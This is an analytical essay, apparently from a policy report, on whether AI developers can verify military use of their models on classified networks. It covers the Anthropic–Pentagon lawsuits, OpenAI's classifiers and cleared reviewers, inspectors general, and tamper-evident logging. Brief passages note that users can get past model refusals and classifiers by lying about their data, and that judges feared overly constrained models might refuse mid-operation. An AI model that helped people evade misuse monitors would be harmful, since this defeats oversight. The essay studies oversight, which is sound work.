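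The developer can end the contract instead, but termination only stops future use, and it may not even do that. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude, and that if Anthropic told them to stop, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Can the threat of an audit deter misuse?

An audit right can still be worth having if the customer behaves better because of it. Suppose the agency would gain *G* from a forbidden use and lose *L* if the developer caught it. If the developer inspects with probability *p* and an inspection finds the breach with probability *d*, the agency has a reason to comply when

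*p* × *d* × *L* > *G*

With a one-in-ten chance of inspection and a one-in-two chance that an inspection discovers a breach, the agency's loss from being caught has to be more than 20 times its gain from the breach to deter it. A developer can raise the chance of inspection by inspecting more often, and can raise the chance of discovery, *d*, by treating missing logs as a breach. A late remedy can still deter the agency if the agency expects it.

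Some evidence suggests that the military takes the threat of exit seriously. In March 2026 the Department of War told a court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the filing as calling this "an unacceptable risk to national security". The Department probably would not have argued this if losing the supplier made no difference. Tillipman likewise thinks that the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk of a shutdown mid-operation.

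But the Department responded to that threat by trying to get rid of Anthropic. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge later overturned, and signed agreements with competitors. A customer with several suppliers has a small *L* because it can move the work elsewhere within weeks. The threat would be stronger if all the suppliers insisted on similar audit rights, though companies competing for the same contracts have little reason to be the first to do so.

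Deterrence probably works better on individuals than on institutions. An analyst who uses the model to look up a former partner could be fired or prosecuted if an inspector finds the session, and the agency's leaders have no reason to protect the analyst. Leaders who order such tracking themselves also control the logs, the inspector's access and the agency's answers to the developer.

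## What can a developer see on a classified or air-gapped network?

A developer can see almost nothing of how a customer uses its model on a classified network. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War, in which Anthropic had to explain how Claude reaches the military's systems and what the company can do with the model afterwards. The Department had good reason to contest that account, but it did not dispute the technical facts in the California case.

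Governments keep classified networks, which carry officially secret information, separate from the internet. Some are strictly air-gapped, while others have a few guarded gateways where software or an official checks each file before it crosses. The developer is in much the same position either way, because the government runs the gateways and decides what may leave.

### How a model gets onto the network

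The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's only role in deployment is to provide the model, either to the Department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract. The rest happens without it:

1. Cloud companies and the Department test the model's security and run their own evaluations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline.
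2. If the results are good enough, the Department approves the model for operational use.
3. The host runs the approved copy inside the network. If the network is air-gapped, somebody has to carry the files in on a physical device or send them over a one-way link.
4. Military staff and contractors use the model, often through an integrator's product.
5. When the Department wants a newer model, the process starts again, and the new copy replaces the old one.

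Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback and requests. It therefore misses some useful information. The Department tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for, so the test prompts would give a developer a fair idea of the planned uses.

The installed copy doesn't change. Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and can't patch it like ordinary software. To update the model, it has to train a complete replacement. Ordinary programs often contact their makers to fetch updates or confirm a licence, which lets the makers count the copies running. A static model on a closed network sends no such signal. If the Department handed back an old copy, Anthropic still wouldn't learn anything about how the Department had used it.

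### Why the records stay inside

Suppose the invented agency moves its model to a classified network, and the analyst pastes in phone records that the agency collected secretly. The prompt is classified, and so is the model's summary, because under US rules a document that repeats or summarises classified information normally takes on the same classification. A log of the session contains both, so the agency can't send it to the developer's ordinary offices.

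Metadata can be just as sensitive. If one military headquarters suddenly doubled its use of a model, an enemy who saw the figures might guess that it was planning an operation. An agency could reasonably refuse to release even weekly totals.

A developer's staff need more than security clearances to see classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classified information since 2009, they must also have signed a secrecy agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has decided they require the particular information for a lawful and authorised government function. Checking whether an agency followed a private company's usage policy is not obviously such a function. The agency could make it one by writing the check into the contract, but it would still decide who had a need to know.

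The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects. Anthropic still could not view the Department's prompts.

### What Claude Gov records

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. From the second layer, Claude Gov keeps only a program that produces risk scores Anthropic can't read. That program can't intervene or affect the model's behaviour.

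The third layer is also looser. By January 2026 the policy for military use permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A reviewer would need to know whose data an analyst was working on, because the same request could be permitted for foreigners' data and prohibited for Americans' data.

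| Evidence | Who has it | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts and results | The Department and cloud companies | Whatever they include in feedback |
| Prompts in real use | The Department's side | Nothing |
| Risk scores | The Department's side | Nothing |
| Complaints about refusals or errors | Users | Whatever the Department or a contractor passes on |
| What users did with the answers | The Department | Nothing |

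Even if the Department could safely release a single number, such as how many prompts had scored above a threshold, the developer would learn very little from it. The classifier from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted sessions, would flag 5,189 of the agency's 1,000,000 sessions, but it would flag about 5,000 even if none were forbidden. The developer could treat the extra 189 as a sign of abuse only if it knew the false-alarm rate very precisely, because a true rate of 0.52% would produce 5,200 flags from permitted sessions alone. The developer can't measure that rate on the agency's traffic unless somebody reads real sessions.

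Complaints are the most natural way for a developer to learn how its model is being used on a classified network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. This didn't involve a classified network, but a military user might also complain if a model refused a task. But users have no reason to complain when a forbidden use goes smoothly. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. They could have given that praise whether or not they had followed the usage policy.

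### How much did Anthropic say it could see?

Before the lawsuits, people close to the dispute disagreed about how much Anthropic could see. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted one source who doubted Anthropic's claim that it had enough visibility into Pentagon operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. Another source said that Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that the military followed its policies.

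In April the company took a much more modest position. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, it argued in a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its technology, or technical control over it, once the Pentagon had deployed it.

The August order may partly reconcile these claims, because it found that Anthropic lacks "direct" visibility. Contractors and officials could still have told the company how they used Claude, and it might have considered that enough. But Anthropic's incentives had also changed between February, when it benefited from appearing to know that the military was respecting its limits, and the court case, when it benefited from showing that it had no means of interfering. The later account deserves more weight because Anthropic gave it in sworn evidence and the Department, which had the most to gain from disproving it, offered nothing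 against it.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Department and Anthropic disagreed bitterly over the limits that nobody outside could check. In autumn 2025 they began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

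On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

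The phrase changes what a reviewer would look for. A legal surveillance programme could still break the contract under Anthropic's terms, but under the Department's terms only an illegal use would. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what is legal. Even if a developer obtained a complete log, it would have to show that the government had broken the law, often on the basis of secret legal opinions.

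The record contains little evidence that Anthropic wanted to supervise operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

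### A question about Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive later spoke to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, and the conversation became evidence against the company.

In the Department's account, the executive questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation, although Anthropic's existing contract with the contractor clearly permitted it. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, and he cited the executive's questioning in the memorandum justifying the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and say Anthropic had raised concerns about the raid.

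Anthropic denied raising concerns and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Before the designation, he had also told the Department that Anthropic did not object to this use of its tools.

The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive's question was about Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or morality, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use.

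Whatever the executive meant, asking the integrator is one of the few ways a developer can learn how a customer uses its model on a network the developer can't observe. The Department treated such a question as a sign that the supplier might sabotage its software, which may discourage some other developers from asking.

### Two courts, two designations

The Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

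In the California case, the Department first argued that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. On 17 March Michael called this "reasonably likely". A week later he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in future models. The Department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version.

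Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument on 27 August. She noted that the Department decides when to deploy each new model and tests it first, and that it had offered no evidence that those tests would miss sabotage. The law in question, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns adversaries who covertly subvert a system, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Lin set the designation aside and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

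On 25 September a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

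Anthropic had argued that it had no back door into Claude and no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The Department could decline an update, but its model would soon be out of date. The judges also worried that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A model could refuse to continue without Anthropic intervening, because the developer trains that tendency into it before delivery.

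Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not intend the Act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

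The two rulings are more compatible than their outcomes suggest. Anthropic has the influence that the D.C. Circuit described because it can change the next version that goes into the network, but it receives no information about how the Department used the last one. A developer could try to obtain records by supplying a new model only to customers that produce them from the old one. After September, that would be a dangerous condition to set for the Department, which might argue that withholding the new model denies it a working system.

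The case was still ongoing in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order from March, but the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

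### Google's classified agreement

Google accepted the Department's standard in April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Department use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

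Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They argued that the company might otherwise be unable to know about harmful uses or stop them. Google answered that it supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper oversight, and that supplying its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Google didn't explain how it would know whether the Department was using the models as Google hoped.

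Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement. He said that Google had conceded it could not veto uses, and that the language on surveillance and weapons was aspirational and not legally binding.

If Turner is right, Google is in a weaker position than Anthropic was, but the difference would matter only if evidence came from outside, because neither company could detect a surveillance programme on a closed network. If a whistleblower exposed one, Anthropic could point to a prohibition in its contract, while Google might have only a statement of what its models were intended for.

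### Should a supplier review military use at all?

The Pentagon objected to more than Anthropic's two red lines. Officials told Axios that the military could not work with a supplier if that meant litigating individual uses "before or after the fact", so they were rejecting later review as well as advance approval.

Secrecy is one reason to keep developers from seeing logs of military prompts. The logs could reveal targets, informants, plans and gaps in what an army knows. Each additional reader could leak them, and a company that stored them would become an obvious target for foreign spies. Military units often keep operations secret even from other units with the same clearances, so it would be odd to give a software supplier broader access than most generals have.

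The Department also appeals to the chain of command. American soldiers answer to a president whom voters can remove, and Congress and the courts can check both, while a developer's executives are unelected. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Even if a company can't intervene at the time, a commander who expects it to judge a decision later might hesitate when a delay would get people killed.

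An army that has built its planning around a model can't replace it quickly, so a supplier that reviews past uses and may withdraw its product also has some power over future uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals judges shared some of this concern. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

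The companies don't claim the right to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued from what Anthropic knew from training and testing Claude, which it did not believe was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it used to, and a supplier has some reason to ask for more than that promise.

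Suppliers also routinely set conditions on what they sell, and a customer that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. But a condition that nobody can check offers little protection, especially when the customer has already objected to it. One of Axios' sources described oversight of how the military had used a model, along with safe deployment, as "the whole game".

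The Department's case is strongest against a company that wants to approve operations or read raw logs in its own offices. It is weaker against review after an operation has ended, because such a review can't stop a mission in progress. The Department could still worry that the developer might withdraw its model, but a contract could reduce much of that risk by requiring the developer to keep supplying the model for a fixed period after any finding of a breach.

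Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, already examine classified programmes, and the congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, so secrecy does not rule out every reviewer. They could review a model's logs without sending any to the developer. But their job is to check whether officials obeyed the law and spent money properly. They would have little reason to look for breaches of a developer's red lines unless the Department had agreed to be bound by them, which it refused to do with Anthropic.

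## Can cleared staff and developer-run filters verify use from inside?

If logs can't leave a classified network, a developer can try to put its own people and software inside the network. OpenAI says it has arranged this with the Department of War. In February 2026, it claimed it could "independently verify" that its red lines were respected, based on four safeguards: the models run only in the cloud; OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software, including classifiers; OpenAI employees with security clearances stay "in the loop"; and OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks it. The right to end the contract produces no evidence of how the models are used, so the claim depends on the other three.

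OpenAI made the claim before it had settled how the safeguards would work. Days later Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said the safeguards' terms were "still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reported that there would then be three months to work out the technical mechanisms. The Intercept has since obtained part of the contract, but the government blacked out the section on oversight. Outsiders mostly have to judge the safeguards by what they could do in principle.

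### Running only in the cloud

A cloud model runs in a data centre, so all requests pass through central servers and the host can record them in one place. A drone running its own copy of the model in the field might never send its records back.

OpenAI argues that the restriction also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. But a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. The log would contain the coordinates but might not show whether an officer had approved them. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

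OpenAI may not hold the logs from a cloud deployment. Cloud companies operate data centres for classified work, so the host may well store the logs while OpenAI supplies only the software that scores them. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who stores them.

The military can also get OpenAI's models in other ways, and a safeguard in one contract doesn't necessarily apply to the others. In June 2026 Amazon announced that GPT models on Bedrock had approval for military work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive information below the secret level (AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)). If Bedrock's ordinary rules apply there, OpenAI receives no content. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a separate $3.5 million contract that was active when OpenAI published its March amendments.

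### What a classifier can recognise

Amodei attacked OpenAI's arrangement in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March, calling safeguards of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. As The Decoder reported, he argued that a model has no way to determine whether the data it is given concern Americans or foreigners, how the customer obtained them, or whether a human will check its answer. A user can often get past its refusals by lying about the data.

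Amodei's technical argument is sound, even though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the work he had lost, and he later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026). The argument applies equally to a classifier that reads the same text as the model.

Suppose an analyst at the invented agency pastes in phone records full of numbers that begin with +1. The classifier can't tell from the prefix whether these people are Americans, because Canada and much of the Caribbean share it, and a foreign visitor may carry an American phone. US surveillance rules also protect permanent residents, whom nobody can identify from a phone number. If the analyst adds that everyone in the records is a foreigner abroad, the classifier cannot check. It would do better if the agency's system labeled each dataset with its source and the legal authority for collecting it. The agency would write the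 labels and could falsify them, but a false label would at least be evidence that somebody had lied.

It also matters who controls the classifier. Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei wrote that Palantir seemed to think Anthropic's real problem was unhappy employees, and that the company needed something to placate them or hide what was happening. OpenAI runs its own classifiers and reportedly doesn't work with Palantir on the Department's projects.

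The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but it is unclear what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful use. Tillipman raised this question, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* treats it as a central weakness of the deal. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had told employees that the government would not force a model to do a task it refused.

The conflict matters less for later review. A classifier that only records a score blocks nothing, so the Department could accept it without giving up any lawful use. It could also keep recording after a user had tricked the model into answering. But someone has to read and judge the flagged sessions, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance.

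### What cleared employees could read

OpenAI promised cleared engineers to help the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop", a phrase it didn't define. Altman's conditions included researchers who would track how the Department used the technology and advise it on risks, according to Briefly's *Pentagon approves OpenAI safety red lines after dumping Anthropic*, a short news summary. The released contract gives the engineers the narrower job of helping government employees set up and use the system, as Biddle reported. An engineer who sits beside an analyst may see many prompts, but mostly while fixing problems, and is there to satisfy the customer.

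A small team of reviewers could detect forbidden use by reading a random sample of sessions. Suppose OpenAI placed ten reviewers at the invented agency, and each read 40 randomly chosen sessions a day. In a quarter with 60 working days, they would read 24,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions. On average, these would include about five of the 200 forbidden ones, and the chance that they included none would be under 1%. The reviewers would also need the warrants and case files, or they might read a forbidden session without recognising it.

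The Department decides whether cleared staff may see any of this. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but an official still has to agree that the person needs a particular set of records. The most sensitive programmes also have their own access lists, so a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance might never learn that a programme to track reporters existed.

People disagree about whether Anthropic's own cleared engineers had this kind of access. In March, thezvi wrote, based partly on private sources, that the engineers could monitor queries on the classified network. The California court later found, on sworn evidence, that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts. Both accounts may be true, since an engineer could see a prompt on site without being free to tell the company about it.

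The government can also remove a reviewer. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that judges should be very reluctant to second-guess a refusal. Contractors' employees can contest the loss of a clearance, but an official can end their access to one programme much faster by deciding that they no longer need it. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the government to accept a replacement for any reviewer it removes.

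Even with full access, the reviewers would work for a company that wants to keep the customer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that industry leaders increasingly help oversee military technologies in which they have a financial stake. Still, a developer's own review is usually the only check on whether customers stay within its red lines.

### Getting a finding out of the network

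The secrecy agreement that every reviewer signs also forbids reviewers from sharing classified information with their managers, unless the managers have a clearance and a need to know. If the Department agreed, OpenAI could get clearances for a few executives and have the reviewers brief them in a secure room. The executives might then know that the Department had crossed a red line but be unable to tell the board why they wanted to end the contract.

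A contract could instead define a short unclassified result in advance, such as "breach", "no breach" or "unable to tell". Officials might object that even one word reveals too much, for instance that a secret programme exists. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and a reviewer with authorised access could formally challenge the classification. But the agency itself would consider that challenge first, and a breach of OpenAI's rules isn't always a violation of law.

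A reviewer who finds something illegal can lawfully report it to an inspector general, who can pass it on to Congress, but the company's managers might never hear about it.

People inside the Department would face pressure too. Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to CNBC. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI asked whether a one-star general could report an abuse without Hegseth moving them to another post.

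### What would count as a breach?

Even a reviewer who could read and report everything would need a clear rule to apply. The first published version of OpenAI's contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics replied that US agencies already buy Americans' data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that no law prevents an agency from buying huge amounts of this data and having AI analyse it (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

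Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, at first said, incorrectly, that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk location data from smartphones and didn't think it needed a warrant. Mulligan later conceded to Transformer that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but maintained that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance.

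On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that covers "commercially acquired" personal information. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it. OpenAI also said the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. The changes closed a gap, but only for surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate".

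The former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The government has long claimed a right to collect Americans' communications incidentally while it targets foreigners. An analyst could ask the model to map a foreigner's contacts, receive a list full of Americans, and truthfully say that the foreigner was the target.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, read the amendment as an unscrupulous Department lawyer might. In a post that thezvi quotes, he argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence. On that reading, an analyst who asked who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day would not be tracking or monitoring anyone, so a reviewer could find the request in the log and still be unable to prove a breach.

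Carson still considered the amendment an improvement if the Department applied it in good faith. Carson also co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract. Mulligan told one critic on X that she had no obligation to share the contract's language.

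Reviewers could also disagree about which law applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so the Department can't loosen its obligations by rewriting a policy. Jain found nothing in the published text that would prevent the Department from doing so.

### Inspectors the government already has

OpenAI has since moved towards leaving oversight to the government. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI wrote that it "is not a government oversight body" and that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". It wants officials with enough authority, expertise and access to oversee high-risk uses, with help from audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles apply to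 its existing work for the Department. They don't strictly contradict the February claim, since OpenAI could run a classifier for officials to use, but they commit OpenAI to much less than verifying use independently.

Several kinds of official already have the clearances:

| Inspector | What they may examine | Who can get in the way | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Department's inspector general | Records available to the Department | The Secretary, on national security grounds, with an explanation to Congress | The Secretary and Congress; often the public, in part |
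| Congressional intelligence committees | Information they request about intelligence activities | Agencies that delay or withhold it to protect sources and methods | Members and cleared staff |
| The Department's privacy and civil liberties officer | Records needed to review privacy and civil liberties | The Secretary, whom the officer advises | The Secretary and Congress; the public, in part |

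An inspector general can reach an unwelcome finding and publish it. In March 2025 Hegseth shared details of planned airstrikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, and in December the inspector general reported publicly that Hegseth had broken Department rules. Hegseth had declined an interview. The app had automatically deleted many of the messages, so investigators relied partly on the copy The Atlantic had published. A review of AI use would face the same problem if the Department hadn't kept the logs.

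The inspector general's 2022 evaluation of Project Maven, the programme behind Maven Smart System, examined how officials managed the contracts, not what analysts did with the software. A review of OpenAI's red lines would have a firmer basis than one of Anthropic's, because the Department has accepted at least the published wording as part of its contract with OpenAI. The office's independence has been less certain since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general and more than a dozen at other agencies.

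Members of Congress can sometimes get a public answer about a secret programme. Senator Ron Wyden's questions led the Defense Intelligence Agency to disclose its purchases of location data. But in 2013, when Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, had reason to know this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public learned the truth a few months later from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

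Any of these inspectors would find some evidence of purpose outside the model's log. A 2016 Department manual requires military intelligence units to document their reasons for certain searches meant to reveal information about Americans, and to audit searches periodically. An inspector could compare those reasons with what analysts asked the model.

None of these inspectors is required to answer a developer's questions, so a developer would usually have to wait for a public report or ask a member of Congress to press for one. Secrecy need not prevent inspectors from sharing a yes-or-no finding, since US intelligence agencies already publish yearly counts of their searches for Americans in one large surveillance database. The Department could agree in its contract to have its privacy officer review a sample of sessions and give the developer a yes-or-no result. But the officer would be reporting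 on the Department's own conduct, so the developer would have to decide how far to trust the result.

Congress could remove some of that doubt by requiring the Department to keep logs and an inspector general to review them. OpenAI said in July that it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, required the Department to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. The team's main task is to write a common framework for assessing the models, but that framework would not show what analysts had asked the models to do.

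## Can logs kept by the customer be trusted?

An inspector can review only what the customer has kept. If the hypothetical agency runs the model on its own network and holds the only log, it may have months to delete the 200 forbidden sessions before anyone asks to see the log. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to make such deletions detectable. Their methods work well, but they protect only the sessions the agency logged.

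### Chaining entries together

A tamper-evident log is built from hashes. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit of a phone number in the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose the agency's software computes each new hash from the latest session and the previous hash:

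*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1), session *n*)

If someone later edits session 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An inspector who recomputes the chain will find that it doesn't match the recorded hashes. But the agency could delete session 500, recompute all the later hashes and hand over a log that shows no mismatch.

To prevent this, the agency has to send the latest hash to an outsider at fixed times, such as midnight every day. It also signs the hash with a cryptographic key, so that it can't later deny having sent it. Once the outsider has Monday's hash, the agency can't change the log of Monday's sessions without causing a mismatch, though it can still change the log of Tuesday's sessions until it sends the next hash.

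In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking hashes as a way to date digital documents. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used their ideas since 1995. Surety's *Our Technology* describes how the company prints a summary hash in The New York Times every week. Anyone trying to rewrite the chain unnoticed would also have to replace the printed copies.

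*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of it and destroys the original. An attacker who seizes the computer on Friday can't recover Thursday's keys, so they can't forge Thursday's entries. But from Friday on, they can make the computer log whatever they want. The agency is in a stronger position than this attacker because it controls the computer from the first entry.

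Schneier and Kelsey also described a version for offline computers. A courier can carry the messages on a diskette, or someone can read out roughly 22 digits over the phone. An air-gapped network could submit its hashes in a similar way. Officials would have to approve each release, but they could approve 64 meaningless characters far more easily than a log of secret conversations.

### A tree of eight entries

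Checking one session against a chain can mean recomputing a great many hashes. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, makes the check much shorter. For eight sessions, the software builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each session, which gives *h*1 to *h*8.
2. It hashes these in pairs, which gives *h*12, *h*34, *h*56 and *h*78.
3. It hashes those in pairs, which gives *h*1234 and *h*5678.
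4. It hashes the last two together, which gives a single hash called the root.

The agency lodges only the root. To prove to an inspector later that session 3 was in the log, it supplies the session and three hashes, *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678. The inspector hashes session 3 and combines the result with *h*4 to get *h*34. Combining that with *h*12 gives *h*1234, and combining *h*1234 with *h*5678 gives a root. If this matches the lodged root, session 3 was in the log when the agency lodged the root, and nobody has changed the session since.

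The inspector doesn't see the text of the other seven sessions, but could guess a short text and check the guess against its hash. A computer can hash all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in minutes, so the software should add a random value to each session before hashing it.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 1,048,576 sessions, so the agency needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that the log includes any one of its million sessions. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). With their tree, proving that the log included an event took about 3 kilobytes of data, while a simple chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

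Their design can also prove that Tuesday's root extends Monday's log rather than replacing it. This stops the agency from starting a second version of its history, as long as everyone who receives a root compares it with the roots the others received. Otherwise the agency could give one root to the developer and a different one to the inspector.

Certificate Transparency uses public logs of this kind to protect the web. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a genuine website from an impostor, but the companies that issue them sometimes issue bad ones. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes logs that anyone can audit, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested. Because the agency's sessions are secret, far fewer people could check its log.

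### What a valid log doesn't prove

A matching root proves that the logged sessions haven't changed since the agency lodged it, but not that the agency logged every session or that the entries were true when the agency made them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from the design's goals.

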